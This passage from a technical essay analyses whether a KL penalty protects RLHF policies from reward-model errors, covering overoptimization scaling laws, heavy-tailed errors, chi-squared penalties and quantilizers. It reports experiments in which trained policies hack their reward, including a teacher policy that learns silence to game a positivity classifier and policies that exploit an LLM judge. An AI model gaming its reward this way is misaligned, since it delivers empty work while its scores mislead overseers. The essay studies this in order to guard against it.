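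The condition allows large overstatements only for rare answers. The proxy can overstate the reward for an answer with reference probability p by at most β log(1/p), which is 4.6β for D and 0.69β for A. Doubling β doubles every error in the set. The proxy also must not overstate the reward on average over the reference model's answers, so if it overstates the reward for one answer, it must understate the reward for others.

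The error in the table overstates only D, so it fails this last requirement and lies outside the set at every β. The guarantee then holds only after we subtract β log Σ p(y) exp(Δ(y)/β). This correction is the same for all policies, so the optimum still has the best guarantee at its β, but the guarantee can be weak. At β = 4 the guaranteed minimum true value is 0.41, while the policy achieves 0.68 and the unchanged reference model achieves 0.63. At β = 1 the guaranteed minimum is only −3.96.

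### Prudent or right

If the errors could be anything in the set, designers who want the best worst case should choose the KL-regularized optimum. This also gives a reason for random answers, which Christiano thought an optimal policy would not need. Spreading probability over several answers protects the policy, just as mixing moves protects a rock-paper-scissors player. At β = 1, a policy that always gives D could be worth as little as 0.39, while the optimum is worth at least 1.44.

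But a reward model has particular errors, not ones chosen to hurt the policy, and designers can form beliefs about them. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that D is worth 5 and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Its expected value is then 1, less than C's 2, so a designer who wants the highest expected value would have the policy always give C. Reasoning from beliefs leads to a corrected reward and a single best answer, as Christiano argued, so randomizing helps only under the worst-case standard.

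The choice of penalty also determines which reward errors it protects against, and nobody derived that set of errors by studying reward models. Brekelmans and colleagues show that penalties based on other divergences protect against different sets. Ortega and Lee point out more generally that every policy maximizes some objective. We therefore learn little from the fact that the KL-regularized optimum is the best response to some set of errors until we know whether real reward models make errors like those.

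The set allows more doubt about answers that the reference model seldom gives, which is plausible because labelers will usually have seen few of them. But rare answers aren't always unfamiliar. Every long answer is extremely rare as an exact string of tokens, even when the reward model has learned from thousands like it. And if labelers compared answers from several models, which Tang and colleagues note is standard practice, the probabilities of one reference model no longer show where the reward model is reliable.

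The derivation shows that the optimum is prudent. Experiments can test the stronger claim that it is the right response to what designers don't know. If it is, policies trained with the penalty should have higher true value than other policies that have moved equally far from the reference model.

### The penalty and early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how optimizing a policy against a proxy reward affects its true value. Measuring true value with people would have required a huge number of judgments, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used its labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

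The gold score rose and then fell, in a regular way. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, the gold score followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a nat of divergence does not represent a fixed amount of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences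 as a substitute for true value.

Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If true values and errors were independent and both normally distributed, picking answers with higher proxy rewards would still raise the true value, though by less than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, and the reward model might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation supports the basic premise of the hedge view.

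Their result for the penalty itself is less favorable. Most of the runs had no KL penalty, but when the researchers added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". At a given distance, penalized policies had higher proxy rewards but not measurably higher gold scores, so the extra proxy reward was essentially all error.

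This is evidence against the stronger claim. The KL-regularized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference model, and in this experiment moving toward it did not increase true value. The evidence is limited because the researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and the policies may have been far from the optimum. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

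### How far the data allow a policy to move

If the penalty works mainly by choosing a stopping point, the practical problem is where to stop. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons allowed better gold scores, but found no clean formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one for a simplified setting, where the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In that setting, a policy that moves K nats from the reference model can gain at most σ√(2K) in true value. Learning from M comparisons also limits the gain to roughly σ√(2 log M), adjusted for how many of them bear on a given prompt, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

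The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A team risks overoptimization if it exceeds this budget, and gives up improvement that its data could support if it stays below it. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons justifies only about 6 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Besides testing best-of-n, they estimated the KL-regularized optimum by reweighting samples, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, using 8,192 answers per prompt, so incomplete training cannot distort the result. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99% of the variation in the estimated optimum's peak gold score, compared with 56% for M itself. Log M did almost as well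 for that proxy, but its square root fitted significantly better for the two larger ones.

Unlike the Bayesian argument, this gives some guidance on choosing β to hedge against a wrong reward. It shows how the penalty should weaken as data accumulate, but a team still has to find the right starting level by measurement.

### Finding the turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that sample several answers and select among them. Its main theorem is that as selection becomes stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Because there is at most one reversal, a simple search could find the best selection strength. The theorem covers best-of-n and a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and comes within 0.007 nats of the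 KL-regularized optimum when proxy rewards are spread evenly.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.63 again at n = 100, so the average changes direction twice. The conclusion holds when the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. The four-answer example meets this condition, since its true values rise from 0 to 2 and then drop to −5.

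The HedgeTune algorithm finds the turning point from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. For the KL-regularized optimum, lowering β raises the average true value as long as proxy reward and true value are positively correlated across the policy's own answers. The turning point comes where that correlation reaches zero. The method needs true scores only once, for calibration, so they could come from a judge that is too expensive to use all the time.

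In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. They compared best-of-n with a softer version that picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the softer version with a tuned β got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

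They then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by an established reward model, with 25% label noise in some runs. Where overoptimization appeared, tuning β made it possible to reach the peak true reward without the later fall. For proxies that disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best policy was the reference model. The right amount of optimization depends on the particular proxy's errors, which can't be determined from the penalty or the reference model.

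### Recent tests against reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used one language model to judge answers and supply the reward, and a stronger model as the gold standard. Because training without a KL penalty led to severe hacking, the paper then tested penalty weights β from 0.001 to 0.1. The policies hacked the judge to a similar degree at every weight. A large enough β would have prevented this by holding the policy at the reference model, so the experiment shows only that no weight in this range helped.

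Another approach is to steer training toward policies for which the reward model is more accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links the reward model's accuracy to the flatness of the solution that training finds. A solution is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely affect the objective. Penalizing large gradients favors flat solutions, and it worked better than a KL penalty on human-preference tasks and on math problems scored by rules or by a language-model judge. Periodically resetting the reference model also led to flatter solutions and more accurate rewards in the paper's experiments, which is hard to explain if rewards can be trusted only near the original reference.

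A penalty can preserve hacks that training would have removed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies automatic checks that accept some hacks along with correct answers. The penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's mix of accepted answers, which includes those hacks. In one setting, training had made hacks rarer than they are in that mix. Raising β to 0.3 undid the improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, training without the penalty drove the share of hacks to 100%, so a pull toward the reference model's mix would have helped. The penalty protects against hacking only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

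### Correcting the reward instead

The penalty can limit the damage from a faulty reward, but the policy still learns from that reward. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object that keeping a policy near its reference also suppresses valuable improvement and hides the question of what the objective should be. They propose changing the training reward to reflect uncertainty about the proxy reward.

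For each prompt, Wang and colleagues consider every set of true rewards whose total difference from the proxy rewards is at most δ. They minimize worst-case regret, which is the gap between a policy's true value and that of the best policy for the same true rewards. They think maximizing worst-case value is too pessimistic. It amounts to subtracting δ times the policy's largest answer probability, whichever answer that is, so it spreads probability without regard to how the proxy ranks the answers. In training, minimizing regret becomes a bonus for sampled answers that have a high proxy reward but a low probability under the policy. The KL divergence has a different role here, because the researchers increase δ as the policy moves away from the reference model.

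In the main experiment, a half-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. PPO reached 1.20, the worst-case-value method reached 0.79, and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, reached 1.27. No run used an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction works better than one. With every method, the policy could still get worse after moving too far.

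The theory behind the correction also has a weakness, as the four-answer example shows. When δ is 10, the exact size of the proxy's error, the formula for minimizing worst-case regret gives D 70% of the time, C 20% and B 10%. The average true value is then −3.00, compared with −0.90 for the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1. The formula ignores how rare D is under the reference model, which is the only sign in the example that D's score might be wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that when the proxy ranks all answers correctly, minimizing regret yields at least as much true value as maximizing worst-case value. But in that case the top-ranked answer is the best one, so no hedge is needed.

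New comparisons of the policy's own answers supply information about which scores are wrong, which the bonus and the KL penalty do not. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting training into k equal stages, and retraining the reward model on new comparisons at each one, raises the final gold score by b d log k, assuming that a and b stay the same across stages. A team that does this should also move the reference model forward with each new round of data, since the old one no longer marks where the reward model is reliable.

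## Reward errors that the penalty does not contain

A team that uses the KL penalty as a hedge assumes that reward errors cannot do much harm while the policy stays close to the reference model. The worst-case guarantee supports this only for errors of limited size. If an answer becomes a thousand times rarer, the largest overstatement of its reward that the guarantee covers rises by only 6.9β.

### Rare, enormous errors

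An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

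Suppose the proxy overstates the reward of a reference-model answer by more than x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. A policy matches the reference model, except that it gives answers with errors above some large t a higher total probability, 10/t. Those errors average 1.5t, so the change adds about 15 to the average proxy reward, however large t is.

| t | Reference probability of an error above t | Policy's probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
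|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The divergence is roughly the frequency of these answers times the log of their density ratio. As t grows, the frequency falls as 1/t while the log grows in proportion to log t, so their product goes to zero. If the policy's probability of giving them falls as 1/t^0.8 instead, the gain grows without limit and the divergence still goes to zero. With an exponential tail, where the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), a gain of 15 requires a divergence of at least 12 nats.

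The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy can in principle produce any distribution over texts. A policy with a tiny divergence from the reference model almost always answers as that model does, so if true values are light-tailed, their average can barely change. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

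The formula for the KL-regularized optimum also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because the sum Z is infinite at every β and so the objective has no maximum. A real model can produce only finitely many texts of limited length, which keeps Z finite, but the largest errors may still dominate it. Even at β = 10, an error of 1,000 multiplies an answer's probability by e^100, which outweighs a reference probability of one in a billion.

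The theorem shows that harmful policies exist near the reference model, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training need not find them. With a fixed β, they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow very large, possibly along with the true value. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts β to hit a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under a cap, a policy can improve its answers, hack the reward more often, or hack it more severely. Once most of the reward comes from hacking, giving up some quality to hack more severely raises the score.

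### When large errors are harmless

A contrary theorem covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. The optimum multiplies each answer's probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V and cancels when we rescale. The optimum therefore shifts the distribution of true values exactly as it would with a perfect reward. As β falls, the average true value rises, without limit if V has no upper bound. (For the optimum to exist at every β, the tail of the error must fall faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does.)

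This is weak support for the hedge. If lowering β always improves the true value, designers have no need to hold the policy back.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a version without KL, in which the system accepts any answer that scores above a threshold. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are good, for three kinds of independent error.

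| Error | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Exceeds x with probability e^(−x) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Exceeds x with probability 1/x³ | 66% | 58% | 51% |

With the power law, a score of 100 nearly always means an error of about 100, and a good answer is barely more likely than a bad one to reach that score. Selection by threshold therefore also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derived the same three patterns for best-of-n. They also showed that a heavy tail can go undetected until n is large, because n draws mostly test the top 1/n of scores. In simulations with up to 512 draws, the true value rose and then fell when errors had the heaviest tails. With a milder heavy tail it did not fall in that range, although in theory it eventually must.

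The assumption that errors are independent of true value is harder to defend. Gui and colleagues considered normal errors whose spread depends on the true value. As n grows, best-of-n converges on the answers whose true value has the noisiest scores. If those are the worst answers, best-of-n ends up choosing them, and in some simulations it did worse than a random pick. In one failing case, the reward model still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

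Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. They say it could also have happened because OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models they tested.

### Measuring the tails

One test used two open reward models, Starling 7B and a model built on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B. The distribution of scores looked roughly normal for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama texts, but was ambiguous for Starling on random tokens.

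Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored only about 2.6 above the Llama model's average, and its log probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the reference and gain only 0.026 in average reward. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and a stronger search might find ones that score higher.

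Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but we can't tell from them whether the errors fall on bad answers. Gui and colleagues checked this for 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt that were already marked right or wrong. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. In one of these, choosing the program that a Starling 7B model scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The spread of the top scores predicted such failures no better than chance, so a team cannot rule them out from the shape of the score distribution.

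Kwa and colleagues propose handling heavy tails by bounding the reward or transforming it until its tail is light. If every reward lies in a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy K nats from the reference policy can change the average reward by at most B√(K/2), which rules out unlimited gains at vanishing divergence. The bound has to apply to each answer's reward, because if only the average were bounded, a policy could still reach the maximum through a few enormous errors.

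Bounding the reward does little about ordinary overoptimization. Beyond 2 nats, Pinsker's limit is wider than the reward range, and the early OpenAI story tasks used KL targets well above that. In the four-answer example with the overrated D, every reward lies between 0 and 5, yet the average true value falls to −0.90 after the policy moves 1.19 nats. Bounding can also introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped rewards would give it no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

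### A reference model that imitates people

The discussion so far has assumed that staying close to the reference model is safe. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption. Designers trust the behavior of certain people, and the reference model is only a prediction of that behavior.

Training the reference model makes KL(people, reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy, reference) small, but KL(policy, people) can still be large. This is because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns both near a third cannot be far from each other.

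Suppose trusted people take some harmful action once in a trillion times, the reference model takes it once in a thousand, and the policy takes it half the time. The KL divergence of the people from the reference model is 0.001 nats, so the reference model looks like an excellent imitation. The policy's divergence is 2.8 nats from the reference model and 13.1 nats from the people. If the people would never take the action, the policy's divergence from them is infinite.

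A careful imitator has to make errors like this in situations it has no data about, because it can't rule out actions that people would never take there and must give them some probability. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. For each hypothesis, they construct a second one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, and from then on predicts that people will pursue the proxy reward as effectively as possible. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. The imitator therefore keeps giving hypotheses of the second kind some probability w, and a policy that behaves as they predict has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log(1/w).

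If w is one in a thousand, that is 6.9 nats for the rest of the policy's life, however long. The theorem bounds the KL divergence by the combined length of the shortest programs that specify the reward, the event and the level of reward the policy aims for, plus a constant. The switch therefore adds little KL divergence when the reward and the event are simple. The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data only makes it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, and this difficulty provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

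No one can build this ideal imitator, and the danger also depends on whether near-maximal proxy reward is harmful and whether the policy is capable enough to find ways to get it. Cohen and colleagues present the theorem as a reason not to aim for ideal imitation in a reference model. They do not conclude that another measure of distance would be better, and they show that limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give any event, would be much worse. Under that limit, a policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy reward, even if the reference model imitates people perfectly.

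### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B was the reference model and also wrote the student's lines. A separate classifier scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. The researchers built the policy so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, rather than using a penalty.

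The policies learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences accounted for most of the KL divergence. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

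Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as high a share of empty replies, although the divergence per token was lower. A policy can therefore change its behavior permanently while its average divergence per token stays small, because the change adds to the divergence only once.

The experiment clearly shows that 10 nats is a loose constraint, but it is less clear that imitation was at fault. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy adopt any behavior that the reference model shows at least once in 22,000 conversations, even if the model is accurate and real people show it just as often. Cohen and colleagues reply that real teachers surely stay silent less often than that. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The policy also learned to stay silent because the reward was crude, and a reward that judged the teaching would have discouraged silence.

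### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the reference model and keeping the KL penalty. The new imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis about the trusted people that remains plausible. If one hypothesis gives action A a probability of 90% and B 10%, and another gives A 60% and B 40%, the imitator chooses A 60% of the time and B 10%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it asks a person what to do.

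If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. Its density ratios are then at least as large as those measured against the people, so

KL(policy, imitator) ≥ KL(policy, people)

and a budget measured against the imitator also limits the distance from the people. An action they would never take has probability zero and an infinite penalty. The principle becomes "don't do anything I might never do".

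Cohen and others proved earlier that the requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also expect that staying this close to human behavior would limit how far a system could surpass people.

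### Penalizing the density ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep an ordinary reference model but change the measure of distance from it. They study offline training, where the only data is a fixed set of comparisons between answers from the reference model. They argue that KL is too weak to keep the policy away from answers that these comparisons cover poorly.

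The chi-squared divergence, written χ², is the average over reference-model answers of (π/p − 1)², where π/p is the density ratio. Expanding the square shows that 1 + χ² is the average of (π/p)². Now let Δ be the reward error, and suppose its square averages σ² over the reference model's answers. We can rewrite the policy's average error as an average over the reference model and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product:

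Σ π|Δ| = Σ p · (π/p) · |Δ| ≤ √(Σ p(π/p)²) · √(Σ pΔ²) = σ√(1 + χ²)

Tang and colleagues used this bound. It requires only a finite σ, so the errors need not be independent or light-tailed. If 1 + χ² is at most 4, the average error is at most 2σ, wherever the errors fall. In the power-law example, 1 + χ² rises from about 100,000 to 100 million from the first row of the table to the last, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero, so a χ² penalty would block all of those policies.

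The two penalties also reweight answers differently. The KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward, while a χ² penalty of β/2 per unit multiplies it by 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference model's average reward. If this formula would give an answer a negative multiplier, that answer gets zero probability and the others adjust. In the four-answer example, r̄ is 0.73, so at β = 1 the multiplier for D is 5.27 and its probability rises from 1% to about 5%.

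| | KL optimum, β = 1.65 | χ² optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of D | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Average proxy reward | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Average true value if D is worth −5 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

The two policies earn the same proxy reward, but the χ² optimum gets less of it from the rare answer D and more from B and C. Its true value also exceeds 0.68, the highest that the KL-regularized optimum reaches at any β. The χ² optimum does better because its penalty on rare answers is stronger, which helps in this example because the only reward error is on D. If D were really worth 5, both policies in the table would be worth 1.51, but the χ² penalty would have to be much weaker to reach the 2.63 that KL achieves at β = 1.

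### What χPO gains

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. If a policy is the KL-regularized optimum for some reward, that reward must equal β log(π/p) plus a constant, so DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the labelers' choices. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/p) with π/p + log(π/p) and clips extreme values. The change amounts to penalizing χ² and KL together. They keep the KL part because the reward can be recovered from the policy this way only if every answer keeps some probability.

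They prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs grows with that policy's own 1 + χ², whereas DPO may need data that cover every policy it could have learned. The proof assumes bounded rewards, labelers who choose according to the standard model of preferences, and a network that can represent the target policy. The best β depends on quantities the team training the model does not know.

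An example in the paper shows how KL fails. Two possible reward functions disagree only about a pair of answers so rare that n comparisons may include neither, in which case the data cannot show which one is good. With a small β, DPO may give most of its probability to the worthless answer, because the exponential weight more than offsets its rarity. With a β large enough to prevent this, the policy gives up too much reward elsewhere. Even at the best β, the shortfall in reward shrinks only as 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons. With χPO the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it requires four times as many comparisons.

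Huang and colleagues then compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, in experiments they call preliminary. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method's summaries won.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, the methods perform within the margin of error of each other. χPO's advantage is that it still works at bad settings, which makes it a useful hedge. A team that can measure true value and stop training in time gains little from χPO.

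*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects this work to the results on heavy tails. The paper covers Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed budget at any order above 1 limits the gain in proxy reward, but a fixed KL budget does not. They ran their test with a reward model whose scores looked light-tailed, which they say is often true of open reward models on ordinary prompts. They made the tail heavy by raising the scores to powers as high as 10, which left the ranking unchanged. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off.

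The same contrast appeared with unaltered scores in a policy trained to produce nonsensical token strings that a reward model overrated. So a reward model that looks well behaved on ordinary text can have a much heavier tail under attack. The comparison of penalties is less conclusive because every run used β = 1. A Rényi divergence above order 1 is never smaller than KL, so the policies trained with it faced a stronger penalty for the same movement. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

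Extra caution can also miss good answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compared exponential weighting with the more cautious linear weighting for choosing among sampled answers in *Best-of-Tails*. They found that linear weighting seldom selects the few excellent answers when high scores are rare, but that its caution is worthwhile when many answers score near the maximum. They therefore adjust the rule for each prompt, which did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

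### What the hedge has to assume

Staying close to the reference model in KL limits the harm from a wrong reward only if two conditions hold. First, large overestimates of an answer's value must be at least exponentially rare under the reference model. Teams can test this on ordinary text, where results so far are mostly reassuring, or enforce it by bounding the reward. Second, the errors must not fall mainly on bad answers. This second condition already fails in some code-writing tasks, and teams can detect the failure only with labels of true value.

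The reference model must also give very little probability to any behaviour the designers fear, including in situations its training data never covered. A χ² penalty doesn't remove this requirement, but it reduces the harm when the reference model fails to meet it. If the reference model takes a harmful action one time in a thousand, a KL budget of 2.8 nats lets a policy take it half the time, while a limit of 4 on 1 + χ² holds it to about 5.5%. That is still 55 times the reference model's rate, and far above the rate of the people the reference model imitates.

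Designers who want the penalty only as protection against reward errors therefore have no particular reason to aim for the KL-regularized optimum. If they trust the reference model and can estimate σ, the χ² bound covers more kinds of error, and they can use it to calculate how much error a given movement away from the reference model could cause.

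## Quantilizers

A χ² limit constrains only an average over all answers, so a policy can still make a few rare answers much more common. Designers could limit the largest density ratio instead. With a cap of 4, an answer that the reference model gives 0.1% of the time could appear at most 0.4% of the time. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with this kind of cap in 2015 and called it a quantilizer.

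MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market. If the reward counts only profit, a system that maximizes it has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by the same incomplete reward, but picks at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take.

### Definition and cost bound

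To build a q-quantilizer, rank the answers by proxy reward and go down the list until their reference probabilities add up to q. Discard everything below that point and divide the remaining probabilities by q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact form:

- Q(y) = p(y)/q for answers above the cutoff
- Q(y) = the probability still left over, for the answer at the cutoff
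- Q(y) = 0 for answers below it.

At q = 1 the quantilizer is the reference model. As q goes to zero, it always gives the highest-scoring answer that the reference model can produce. In the four-answer example with q = 0.1, the top tenth of the reference model's probability is made up of 0.01 from D and 0.09 from C, so the quantilizer gives D 10% of the time and C 90%.

No density ratio exceeds 1/q. Answers above the cutoff have a ratio of exactly 1/q, and the answer at the cutoff gets at most that much. Now let Δ(y) again be the amount by which the proxy overstates answer y, and suppose that it is never negative. We can then call it a hidden cost, and

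Σ Q(y) Δ(y) ≤ Σ [p(y)/q] Δ(y) = (1/q) Σ p(y) Δ(y)

The average error of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the reference model's, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. Individual errors can be arbitrarily large, provided their average under the reference model is finite. For example, if an error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, the average of its square is infinite, so the χ² bound gives no limit. But the average error is 2, so a 0.2-quantilizer has an average error of at most 10.

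### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other policy has a better guarantee if designers know only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most k under the reference model.

Let t be a policy's largest density ratio, and let p be the reference probability of the answer where it occurs. In the worst case, only that answer has a hidden cost, which is then k/p. The policy gives this answer with probability tp, so its average hidden cost is tk. To get the most proxy reward without exceeding a ratio of t, a policy should give the highest-scoring answers t times their reference probability and never give the others. That policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/t.

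The guaranteed true value is therefore the quantilizer's average proxy reward minus k/q, and a designer who knows k can choose q to maximize this guarantee. In the four-answer example, the best choice for k = 0.1 is q = 0.2, which guarantees 1.65, and the best choice for k = 0.5 is q = 0.5, which guarantees 0.46. If k is 1, the best guarantee is −0.27, which comes from leaving the reference model unchanged. Taylor's follow-up post, *Another view of quantilizers*, adds the option of doing nothing, which the agent takes when no quantilizer has a guarantee above zero.

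The theorem resembles the adversarial argument for the KL-regularized optimum. Both show that a policy is the best response to an imaginary adversary, but the two adversaries can choose different errors. In the KL case, the largest possible overstatement grows only with log(1/p). Against the quantilizer, it can reach k/p, so it rises a thousandfold when an answer becomes a thousand times rarer. The KL-regularized optimum is therefore not the only prudent policy, and designers who know only the average size of the errors have a better argument for using the quantilizer instead.

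### The four answers again

At q = 0.2, the top fifth consists of exactly C and D. The table compares the quantilizer with two KL-regularized optima in the case where D is really worth −5. One of these optima has the same average proxy reward as the quantilizer.

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | KL optimum, β = 1.17 | KL optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Probability of D | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
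| Average proxy reward | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.63 |
| Average true value | 1.65 | −0.26 | −0.90 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 1.61 | 0.75 | 1.19 |

The quantilizer moves farther from the reference model in KL than either optimum, yet it gives the bad answer far less often. It gets its proxy reward by dropping A and B, while the optima get much of theirs from D. For every q between 0.06 and 0.92, the quantilizer's true value exceeds 0.68, the highest the KL-regularized optimum reaches at any β.

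A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the rewards. If D's proxy reward rises from 5 to 10, the quantilizer doesn't change, while the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 goes from giving D 35% of the time to about 99%. A team that rescales its rewards therefore has to adjust β but not q.

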